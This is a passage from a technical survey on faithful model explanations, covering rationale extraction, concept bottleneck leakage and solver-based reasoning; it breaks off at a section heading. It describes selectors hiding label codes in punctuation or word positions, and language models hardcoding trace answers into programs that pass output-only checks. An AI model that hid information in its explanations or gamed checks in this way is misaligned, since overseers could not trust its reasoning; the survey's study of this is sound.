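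The final formula penalises information in the mask but not in the text the mask keeps. As Paranjape and colleagues point out, a mask that keeps everything reveals nothing about the input by itself, yet it passes on the whole text. A small π prevents this. But it doesn't favour meaningful selections, because the penalty for keeping any two sentences out of ten is the same 7.2 bits, whether they contain the evidence or their positions merely encode a label.

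Paranjape and colleagues tested the method on tasks for which people had marked rationales. The first three score columns below show F1 on the task itself. The last column shows F1 for agreement with the human rationales, where two passages match if they share at least a tenth of the text they cover together.

| Task | Share kept (%) | Full text | Selected sentences | Human rationales | Agreement |
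|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 20 | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.8 | 45.5 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 25 | 66.8 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 24.3 |
| Movies (sentiment) | 40 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 | 39.6 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 20 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 | 16.5 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 20 | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.7 | 10.0 |

These scores come from BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, and are now dated, but the comparison between columns is still informative. Hiding most of the text lowered scores by 0.4 to 7 points. The selected rationales agreed poorly with human ones, and on MultiRC and Movies, marking the whole text as the rationale would have produced higher agreement scores. Predictors given the human rationales did better than those given the full text on every task, perhaps because people removed distracting material. But if the annotators knew the correct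 answer when they marked the text, their choices may also have revealed it.

Two details determine how strictly this bottleneck limits the predictor to the selected sentences. The vectors of the selected sentences could carry information about the deleted text, so Paranjape and colleagues apply the mask in every layer of the predictor. However, on tasks with a separate question, the predictor always receives the question too, and it doesn't need the selected sentences for any part of the answer that it can predict from the question alone.

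### FRESH and separate training

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found joint training unreliable. With Lei's method, scores on one sentiment task ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending only on the random seed. Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts one after another:

1. A support model learns the task from the full text. Its attention weights or gradients give each word an importance score.
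2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed length.
3. A new predictor learns the task from the extracted words alone.

The importance scores don't have to explain the support model faithfully, because the support model doesn't make the final prediction. The table shows the best version of each method, again with models from the BERT family.

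| Task | Share kept (%) | Full text | Joint training (Lei) | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | 20 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AG News (topics) | 20 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | 10 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movies | 30 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Jain and colleagues also ran a user study in which people took the predictor's place. Three annotators judged each of 100 texts per task from the extracted words. They classified 92% of movie reviews correctly with FRESH's continuous passages, 88% with Lei's method, and 99% with passages that people had marked. With randomly chosen passages of the same length, they still classified 84% correctly, so FRESH's selection added eight points. On MultiRC, people scored 69% with FRESH and 65% with random passages, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 texts. People found continuous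 passages much easier to read than scattered words. The study measures how plausible the extracted words are and whether they suffice for a human reader, not how the trained predictor used them.

FRESH is faithful by construction, as the paper's title claims, in the sense that its predictor has only the extracted text to use. This claim is correct about dependence, and it is stronger than any conclusion one can draw by editing a chain of thought while the model can still see the question. But Jain and colleagues concede that they can't readily say why the extractor chose a given passage, or how the predictor gets from the passage to its answer. The support model has already read the full text and learned to classify it, so a decision about the answer may already have influenced which words the extractor chose.

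### A code made of selected words

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) describe a failure they call degeneration. For example, a selector that can classify reviews accurately by itself could keep only a single full stop from every positive review and a single comma from every negative one, and the predictor would learn what each mark stands for.

The punctuation mark is sufficient, complete and necessary, as is any channel that carries only a verdict. The answer depends entirely on the mark, but the mark doesn't explain the answer, because only the selector interpreted the review. Joint training doesn't prevent this, because a reliable code achieves the same low prediction loss as a real explanation.

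The selector can also signal the class through the positions of the words it keeps, even if the words themselves are the same. In another example from Yu and colleagues, it keeps the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. A positive or negative verdict takes only one bit. The position of one word in a 145-word review can carry about 7 bits, and the positions of 14 words can carry about 63.

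*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves a general version of this. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector can encode the label in its choice of at most one feature, and the predictor never has to use that feature's value. A penalty that grows with the number of selected features makes this code the best solution. The length penalty that Lei and colleagues introduced to make rationales readable therefore favours the code over a phrase that contains real evidence for the label.

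Showing that trained systems use such codes is harder. Yu and colleagues trained Lei's design on reviews of a beer's appearance, with strict limits on the length of the selection, and it tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could have divided the colours into a positive and a negative group and selected a colour from whichever group matched its verdict. Accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% with the full text, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the code didn't generalise. That is reasonable, but accuracy might also have been lower because colour is weak evidence of how much a reviewer liked a beer. The colour words would still have scored well on Lei's measure of precision, because they are in sentences about appearance.

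Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for codes more directly by training a separate classifier to predict the original system's decision from the mask alone, without any words. The classifier's accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| Task | Uniform guessing | Masks from joint training (Lei) | Masks from FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
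| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| AG News (topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |

The masks do contain information about the decisions, but uniform guessing is a weak baseline because a mask also reveals the length of the text, which may differ between classes. In a second test with a better comparison, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted decisions from the number of commas, dashes, capital letters and similar marks, first in the full text and then in the selected words. For Lei's method, selection raised accuracy by between 4 and 7 points on three datasets, so the selection of these marks was related to the decision. Neither test shows that the predictors relied on this information, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. Testing that would require changing the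 mask or the punctuation while keeping the meaningful words, and checking whether the predictions changed.

### Whether separate training removes the code

In FRESH, the predictor's errors never influence the extractor, so the two cannot develop a code together, which removes one cause of the problem. But the extractor still relies on scores from a support model that learned the labels, so it may happen to select different positions or different punctuation for different classes. A predictor trained on the extracts will use any such regularity that lowers its loss. The mask-only results for FRESH were above uniform guessing on every task, and punctuation counts from its extracts scored 1 to 4 points higher than those from the full text on four datasets. This advantage over the full text was smaller than for Lei's method on all three datasets where both had results. Separate training therefore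 appears to weaken the code without ruling it out.

It doesn't help with a subtler failure that Jacovi and Goldberg call the dominant selector. In their invented film review, the writer found the movie about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative and passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the answer positive. The rationale is readable, the predictor uses its ordinary meaning, and the answer depends on it completely, but the rationale doesn't include "Iran", the word that determined the answer.

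A deleted word may have influenced which words were selected, so someone disputing the system's decision can't conclude from the highlight that the word had no influence.

### Checking the words left behind

If the selector sends only a comma, the useful words must still be among the deleted ones. Yu and colleagues use this to detect codes. They add a complement predictor, which tries to classify the text from the deleted words, and train the selector to make that task hard. With R for the selected words and Rᶜ for the rest, the condition they want is

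H(Y|Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y|R) + h,

so that the deleted words leave at least h more uncertainty about the label than the selected ones. They prove that a selection which meets this condition, suffices for prediction and stays within the length limits minimises their training objective.

They tried this on Lei's design and on an "introspective" selector, which first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that label as an extra input when choosing words. The introspective selector is a severe test because it makes a code easier to form. The table shows accuracy on appearance reviews for predictors given the selected words and for predictors given the deleted ones.

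| System | From selected words (%) | From deleted words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lei | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Lei with complement control | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Introspective with complement control | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Without complement control, the introspective system almost matched the full-text accuracy of 87.1% while leaving nearly all the evidence in the deleted words, as one would expect if the selected words were a code for the answer. With complement control, the deleted words became much less useful, and the system's accuracy fell by less than two points. But a predictor given only the deleted words still reached 73.6%, far above the 51.3% achieved with no words, so much of the evidence remained outside the rationale. Complement control made little difference to Lei's original design.

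Even perfect complement control, which forces the evidence into the rationale, would not ensure that the predictor uses it. If the length limit allows one more word, a selector could send all the meaningful phrases and add a comma or a full stop to signal the answer, and the predictor could read only the punctuation. The deleted words would still be uninformative, and every condition would hold.

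### Attacking the predictor

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the problem can start before any useful code exists. A selector that samples words unevenly can link a meaningless pattern to a label, even if the two are unrelated in the original data. The predictor learns this link, its success rewards the selector for strengthening it, and the pattern becomes a code.

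As evidence, they trained a selector to keep 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment. But the 95% accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, which suggests that the first predictor had largely memorised its training examples, and the full-text predictor may have done badly because it had never seen fragments. The result does support the more modest claim that a predictor's accuracy during training is poor feedback about whether the selected words mean anything.

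Their repair adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50–50 answer on whatever the attacker picks, so it stops treating the full stop as a sign of a positive review. The attacker can also pick real praise from a negative review, but Liu and colleagues argue that the predictor will still learn from real praise because it occurs more often in positive reviews.

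Across nine settings on beer reviews, adding the attacker raised agreement with human-marked words by 0.9 to 9.0 F1 points over the standard design. Results on reviews of hotel service show why success is judged by agreement rather than accuracy. The standard design was right 97.5% of the time, but its selected words had an F1 of only 33.5 with the human rationales. With the attacker, accuracy was 97.0% and F1 was 47.1. Attacks succeeded about half the time on the repaired predictors, close to chance, and very often on the standard ones.

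This is progress, but agreement with people remains an indirect measure of whether a code is present. All the text experiments used a single random seed. With BERT instead of a small recurrent network, the best version reached F1 scores of only 33 to 41 on the three beer tasks, so the method does not yet reliably recover the words that people would choose. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding by Zheng and colleagues that some earlier repairs aren't guaranteed to prevent degeneration.

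### Restricting what the selector knows

A stricter remedy limits the information available to the selector. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) proposes sequential unmasking, in which the selector chooses features over several rounds. It bases each choice only on the values it has already revealed, and it can't undo a choice. In a medical record, it might always reveal the patient's temperature first, then reveal the white-cell count only if the temperature is high.

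The selector passes on every value it reads, so its choices can't encode the hidden values or a label computed from them. Anyone who has the revealed values and knows the selection rule could work out the mask. This design rules out both the comma code and the dominant selector. It suits records with fixed fields better than prose, where a selector that hasn't yet read any words has no basis for choosing which of 145 to reveal.

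Jacovi and Goldberg propose the opposite order, which they call predict-select-verify. A predictor first classifies the full text. A selector then looks for words that would lead the same predictor to the same answer, and the system checks that they do. Accuracy can't fall, because the selector runs after the decision and can't influence it. For the same reason, the selected words are no longer a bottleneck. They are enough to produce the answer, but the predictor made its decision from the full text and may have relied on other words.

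Recent applied work also tends to give up the bottleneck when accuracy matters. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) found that predicting from the rationale alone was significantly worse than predicting from the full report, much as Wiegreffe and colleagues found for everyday questions. So when the paper compares pipelines with models that write an explanation and a prediction in a single pass, the pipeline's classifier receives both the report and the explanation. With Llama-3.1, the pipeline scored 0.812 and the single-pass model scored 0.779. Both systems produce an explanation, so this comparison doesn't show whether having one improved the predictions. Because the classifier also receives the report, the architecture doesn't guarantee that any particular answer depends on the explanation.

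## Concept bottleneck models: predicting from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model answers from a fixed list of attributes that people have named in advance. The list has the same entries in the same order for every input, so the encoder can't signal a verdict by choosing what to include, as a word selector can. Koh and colleagues gave the design its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Suppose the task is to name a bird from a photograph. The encoder g looks at the photograph x and fills in two entries, "black wings" and "hooked beak". The predictor f never sees the photograph and names the species from the two entries:

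ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Here ĉ is the list of concept values predicted by the encoder, and ŷ is the predicted species. The training data must contain the true concept values, c, as well as the true species, y. The concept annotations tie each entry in the list to its name, but they are expensive. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that a task with m concepts costs m times as much to annotate, so few such datasets exist.

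Koh and colleagues introduced three ways to train the two parts. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) write them as follows, where L_c is the error on the concepts and L_y is the error on the label.

- Independent training: g minimises L_c(g(x), c), and f separately minimises L_y(f(c), y), learning from the true concept values.
- Sequential training: g learns as before, and f then minimises L_y(f(g(x)), y), learning from g's outputs.
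- Joint training: g and f together minimise λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y).

With λ = 0, joint training ignores the concept annotations and produces an ordinary network.

A person can check the list of concepts and correct it. If the encoder marks an owl's beak as straight, a person who sees that it is hooked can change the entry, and the predictor then classifies the species again from the corrected list. When Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts of a melanoma classifier with clinicians' annotations, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 83.8%. They note that newer systems use the same design when a language model answers fixed questions about an input and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

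### What a score of 0.83 can carry

The encoder usually produces a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. A hard model rounds the score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor, while a soft model passes on the score itself. A score of 0.83 for "black wings" should mean that the encoder is fairly confident. But joint training also adjusts the encoder to reduce errors in predicting the species, so the encoder can learn to use the decimals to carry information other than its confidence.

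Take four equally common species:

| Species | Black wings | Hooked beak | Score for "black wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Crow | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Snowy owl | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Egret | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The two concepts can't separate ravens from crows. A birdwatcher would look at the tail, which isn't on the list. A hard model with perfect concept predictions classifies every owl and egret correctly but can only guess between ravens and crows, so its accuracy is 75%. A soft model with the scores above can reach 100%. Its concept accuracy is also perfect, because 0.83 and 0.99 both round to 1, and a reader would see only slightly less confidence about the crow's wings than the raven's.

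Suppose someone confirms that a crow's wings are black and the score becomes 1. The predictor has learned that very high scores mean ravens, so it changes its answer from crow to raven, even though the encoder and the person were both right about the wings.

Parisini and colleagues imagine how the same thing could happen in medicine, with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so training may push that information into the concept scores. Correcting the grade could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. They also trained models on an artificial task with two concepts, where the label was 1 if either concept was present. With λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the label more closely than the concept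 itself.

Rounding removes the decimals, but it can lower accuracy a lot. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured this with deliberately incomplete concept lists. On MPI3D, a set of artificial images, the task was to name an object's shape, and the list left out the object's horizontal position, which the model needed. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 24.2% for a hard one. Every model identified the listed concepts perfectly, so the ordinary model's extra accuracy must have come from information that the concept names don't convey. On three sets of real photographs, the hard model lost 1 to 5 points of accuracy.

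Rounding concept values to yes or no does not by itself rule out a hidden code, because a long list of concepts has room for one. A standard set of bird photographs has 200 species and 312 annotated attributes. Naming a species takes fewer than 8 bits, while 312 yes-or-no entries can carry up to 312 bits. Parisini and colleagues say that hard models cannot leak, but they define hard models as independently trained, which means the predictor learns only from true concept values and cannot learn a private meaning for the encoder's outputs. Without that condition, leakage is possible. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) cite a finding by Mahinpei and colleagues that hard concepts do leak, though less than soft ones.

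### Leakage as excess information

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two forms of leakage. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is information about the label that a predicted concept carries beyond what the true concept carries. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is information that two predicted concepts carry about each other beyond what the true ones do. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the two measures as

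CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)),

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ))).

In the bird example, the species has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing whether the wings are black provides 1 bit, while the score provides 1.5 bits because it also separates ravens from crows. CTL for this concept is therefore (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25.

For interconcept leakage, suppose that egrets get a wing score of 0.08 instead of 0.02, so that the wing score also reveals whether the beak is hooked. The true concepts share 0.31 bits of information because black-winged birds in this example never have hooked beaks, but the predicted concepts share 0.81 bits. Dividing the excess of 0.5 bits by the square root gives an ICL of about 0.39.

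Both measures examine concepts singly or in pairs, so they can miss information that only appears when the predictor combines several scores. Makonnen and colleagues instead use the whole list at once:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c).

In the original bird example, this is half a bit, because the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about each of half the birds and the scores remove it.

All of these quantities must be estimated from samples. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts, then use the difference between the two average losses as the estimate. They tested this on synthetic data with 30 levels of built-in leakage. The estimates generally fell as leakage fell, but their size and steadiness varied with the type of classifier, the amount of noise and the number of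 concepts. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. The estimates will always depend somewhat on the classifier, because the method measures only the information that a particular kind of classifier can use.

Moreau and colleagues estimate mutual information by comparing how common each score is within its class and overall:

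Î(ĉ;y) = (1/N) Σ log[p̂(ĉₙ|yₙ) / p̂(ĉₙ)].

A score of 0.83 is four times as common among crows as among all the birds, so each crow contributes 2 bits. Moreau and colleagues estimate how common a score is by placing a bell curve on every observed score and adding the curves up. With 1,000 birds, their rule gives each curve a width of about 0.12, not much less than the gap of 0.16 between crows and ravens. The curves therefore overlap, and the estimated leakage is only about half of the true half bit. They use this estimate as a training penalty, which may therefore be too weak against codes that rely on small differences between scores.

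### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage follows from the training objective. Each concept j has its own part of the representation, zⱼ, and the objective trains zⱼ to predict that concept. It does not penalize zⱼ for encoding other information as well. In the worst case, zⱼ could encode the whole photograph and still predict "black wings" perfectly.

That argument is correct about soft models, but "never" is too strong for the design in general, because a hard, independently trained model does restrict its predictor to the concept values. Even in a soft model, the predictor receives information about the photograph only through the representation, so its answer does depend on the channel. But the channel can carry information beyond the named concepts, so a person who reads only the names may not see what determined the answer.

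Their remedy adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information about the input that zⱼ holds once the true concept is known. As in the derivation for extracted rationales, they replace this with an upper bound that a network can compute:

I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) ≤ E[KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ))].

The reference distribution q depends on the true concept, so information about the concept itself costs nothing. With bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the bound reduces to a squared distance, and the training loss becomes

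L_y + β Σ L_c + γ Σ (zⱼ − target(cⱼ))².

For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. On the unbounded scale behind the scores, 0.83 corresponds to about 1.6 and 0.99 to about 4.6. The penalty pulls both towards 3, which narrows the gap between crows and ravens. Random noise added to zⱼ makes any small remaining gap harder to detect.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by calculating how much of the uncertainty about attributes left off the concept list the representation removes, beyond what the true concepts remove. The table shows the results, in percentages, for an ordinary model, a hard model, and a model under the strongest penalty.

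| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shape) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (object shape) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 29.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 70.5 |
| CUB (bird species) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

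On the two artificial datasets, the penalty eliminates leakage, and accuracy falls to about the level of the hard model. On CIFAR-10, leakage barely changes, although accuracy drops by 3 points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult on such varied images.

The size of a leak is also a poor predictor of its effect. On Shapes3D, the weakest penalty cut leakage to 2.5% and left accuracy at 100%, while a stronger one cut leakage to 0.2% and accuracy fell to 32.2%. The left-out attributes were the colours of the floor and wall, so the model under the weakest penalty had probably leaked the object's shape directly while revealing little about the colours. On MPI3D, the hard model's representation leaked 28.2%, as much as the ordinary model's. None of this helped its predictor, which receives the representation after rounding, whereas leakage was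 measured before it.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that removing leakage makes sense only if the concept list is complete, meaning that I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0. Real lists are rarely complete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can know in advance every concept that a future task will need. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model that answers strictly from the list will struggle to recognise reptiles. On the bird photographs, accuracy fell as the list got shorter, especially for the training methods that limit leakage.

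On this view, some leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when people correct its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes to achieve this by training the model to predict the label well when every concept has its correct value. Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without giving a measurable definition of interpretability.

Experiments by Skirzyński and colleagues support part of this case. They built a dataset of two types of fictional robot that differ in their body parts. One concept list replaced "pointy or flat feet" with the six kinds of foot in the training data, but 40% of the test robots had other kinds. With this list, the standard model, whose predictor learned from true concept values, was 77.6% accurate. A concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score,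 was 85.8% accurate. Correcting every concept narrowed the gap, raising the standard model to 85.7% and the CEM to 87.6%. With a complete list and the same corrections, the standard model was more accurate, at 92.0% against 89.2% for the CEM.

Leakage can also make corrections harmful. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a model on 25 bird species with concepts that another network had labelled automatically. Replacing every predicted concept with its true value lowered the model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. The same replacement raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single training run, and some of the fall may reflect machine labels that didn't match the true attributes. For the robots, they ran a control that gave each model its own concept predictions back, rounded to 0 or 1. With automatically labelled concepts, accuracy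 fell by a similar amount even though no yes-or-no answer had changed, so the models must have relied on something else in the scores.

Some concept lists are complete. In another task, a model checks a Sudoku board against 27 constraints, which together determine whether the board is valid. At a target accuracy of 99% and the higher image resolution, the standard concept model could decide 79.8% of boards without help, while an ordinary network could decide only 2.6%.

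One of Espinosa Zarlenga's replies to the critics fails for hard models. The paper says that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions, even without leakage. The hard bird model's concepts don't explain why a particular bird is a raven, but they do explain why the prediction is uncertain, because the predictor receives only "black wings, no hooked beak". The soft model predicts the right species, but from information that isn't on the list. A user who wants the right species may well prefer the soft model, while someone who needs to know what the answer depends on has a reason to prefer the hard one.

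### Low leakage when the answer ignores the concepts

Even a model with almost no measured leakage may not use its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated both leakage scores for four designs trained on the incomplete robot list, using one training run of each. The last column below, from their control experiment, gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a model receives its own rounded concept predictions back. It is averaged over ten runs and covers only the robots selected for correction.

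| Model | CTL | ICL | Change from own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

(ProbCBM represents concepts as probability distributions over vectors, and ECBM trains concept detection and label prediction together on one encoding of the image.)

ECBM has by far the lowest leakage of these designs, but until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concepts therefore don't need to carry extra information about the label. It resembles the toy model that states the bit F correctly in its rationale while computing the answer from the prompt. CTL and ICL compare the predicted concepts with the true ones, and neither formula accounts for which inputs the predictor uses.

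A simple correction test would also mislead here. Correcting one of ECBM's concepts can change its answer, which looks like evidence that the answer depends on the concepts, but the correction itself switches the model to predicting from concepts. Feeding ECBM's own concept predictions back to it reveals the switch, because its accuracy changes even though the concepts stay the same. The standard model's accuracy doesn't change under this test, although its leakage scores are higher than ECBM's.

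High leakage doesn't prove that a model uses the leaked information, either. For robots with unfamiliar feet, every foot concept on the incomplete list is false, so the list can't convey whether the feet are pointy. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the CEM's concept vectors for these robots, and it recovered the shape 99% of the time. The CEM's own predictor used little of this information. It had learned from robots with familiar feet, and classifiers trained on those robots recovered the unfamiliar shapes only 30% to 90% of the time, depending on the training run.

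## Plans and programs carried out by a separate solver

A trained predictor can learn a private meaning for its input, such as treating a score of 0.83 for "black wings" as "crow", but a Python interpreter can't, because its rules were fixed before the encoder was trained. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of software as the predictor. A language model translates the question into a program, and a deterministic solver runs it to get the answer. One of the failures that motivated the paper was a maths problem to which a model answered 0, although 0 appeared nowhere in its chain of thought.

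The model's output mixes English and code. In the English comments, the model splits the question into subquestions, lists the dependencies between them, and gives the support for each. It writes the code to answer them in Python for arithmetic, Datalog for facts and logical rules, or PDDL for planning a robot's actions.

### A word problem

One of their examples starts with 3 cars in a car park and asks how many there are after 2 more arrive. Simplified, the program looks like this:

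```
cars_at_start = 3                        # 1. cars at the beginning
cars_arriving = 2                        # 2. cars that arrive
total = cars_at_start + cars_arriving    # 3. depends on 1 and 2
print(total)
```

The interpreter prints 5. If someone changes the second line to `cars_arriving = 4`, it must print 7, because it never receives the question and the third line adds the values set in the first two. A language model that still had the question in its context might detect the discrepancy and answer 5 anyway. The interpreter also reads only the written symbols and has no access to the language model's hidden states, so the program is a true token channel.

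Some edits to the program don't change its answer. Replacing `2` with `1 + 1` still gives 5, and so does rewriting the comments, because the interpreter skips them. Lyu and colleagues didn't force the comments to match the code in their main experiments, so a comment could describe an addition while the code subtracts. Someone who read only the English comments couldn't be sure how the code computed the answer.

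The code does make explicit which steps depend on which. In free text, a step can draw on earlier sentences that it doesn't appear to use. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure this hidden dependence for a step Aᵢ as

I(Aᵢ; other earlier steps | q, σ(Aᵢ)),

where q is the question and σ(Aᵢ) is a minimal set of earlier steps from which Aᵢ follows. When an interpreter computes `total`, the equivalent quantity is zero by construction, because the two variables it adds determine the result.

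Lyu and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, it beat ordinary chains of thought on nine of them. The relative gains in accuracy were 6.3% on maths word problems, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on questions that combine several facts and 21.4% on working out family relationships. With GPT-4 and Codex, the method set records for prompting with a few examples on seven datasets and reached at least 95% on six. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the guarantee that the answer depends on the stated reasoning holds whatever the accuracy.

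### What the guarantee covers

The answer follows from the program, but Lyu and colleagues don't claim to explain how the language model came to write it. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar design for logic problems, says that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Dependence doesn't require this condition. If the model mistranslates the question, the solver's answer will probably be wrong, but it still follows from the program, and a reader can find the faulty line.

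A correct program can also fail to show how the model reached its answer. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The language model writes down the densities of pears and water, then turns them into Datalog statements, and the solver only compares the two numbers. Changing the pear's density would change the answer, so the answer does depend on that number. But the program can't show whether the model used the density to work out that pears float or chose a density to fit that conclusion.

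In the limiting case, the program returns a constant:

```
print(5)
```

This is the verdict-only channel again. The answer depends on the program, but the solver does no reasoning. Changing a value in the question without asking the model for a new program is a simple way to expose this. If the car park starts with 10 cars, the first program needs only a new value in its first line to give 12, but the constant program has no starting value to replace.

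The other degenerate channel, a copy of the question, is harmless here. A Python interpreter can't solve a word problem written in English. A logic solver can work from a formal restatement of the question, but it reasons with a known algorithm that anyone can inspect, which is the purpose of the design.

### Solving the problem before writing the program

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before the program. The model may work out the answer in this trace, which is not part of the channel because the solver never reads it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,000 traces and programs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. It left out closed models such as Claude and GPT-5, whose developers provide at most a summary of the trace.

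The problems involved scheduling meetings, planning a day of visits around a city, solving logic grids and rearranging blocks. The models wrote some programs in Python, which had to search for a solution themselves. Others were for Z3 or a PDDL planner, and only had to describe what a solution must satisfy, because the solver does the search. Another language model then labelled every paragraph that assigned, tested or ruled out values for the unknowns. It agreed with a human's blind labels on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

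The models had done at least some of the solver's work in 85% of traces, and in 77% the labelled paragraphs alone contained a complete answer, but most programs didn't use that answer. The table shows how the 1,791 programs that ran related to the answers in their traces, and how often the programs were correct when the trace's answer was wrong.

| Program | Number | What it takes from the trace | Correct despite a wrong trace |
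|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 47 | The whole answer | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | 88 | Some decisions, such as whom to visit first | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | 28 | A search order or tie-break that leads to the trace's answer | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | 1,628 | Nothing | 32% of 84 |

Forty of the 47 hardcoded programs came from GPT-OSS on the city-visits task in Python. In one case, the model worked out in its trace that someone should leave Nob Hill at 10:58, travel for 17 minutes and meet Robert from 11:15 to 1:15. The program stores these steps as a list of sentences and prints it.

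The zero in the table is almost true by definition, since a program that prints a wrong answer counts as wrong. It is more worrying that all 26 hardcoded programs with a correct answer in the trace passed the usual check, which tests only the output. The row for independent programs also needs some care, because 37 of the 84 printed exactly the same wrong answer as the trace. The model may have misread a condition once and used that misreading in both the trace and the program, or the judge may have missed a subtler kind of copying.

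A trace without visible solving also doesn't prove that the model hadn't found the answer, because it could have done so in its hidden states. Amonkar and colleagues compared programs with traces but didn't edit the traces, so their labels describe what the programs contain and can't show what caused a model to write them. Still, programs are much easier to check than an ordinary chain of thought, because anyone can find a constant or a fixed order of visits in the source code.

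Traces contained more solving when the program was written in Python than in the other languages. On the city-visits task, the average share of the trace spent on solving was 20 percentage points higher with Python than with Z3, which chooses the order of visits itself.

### Keeping the values from the model

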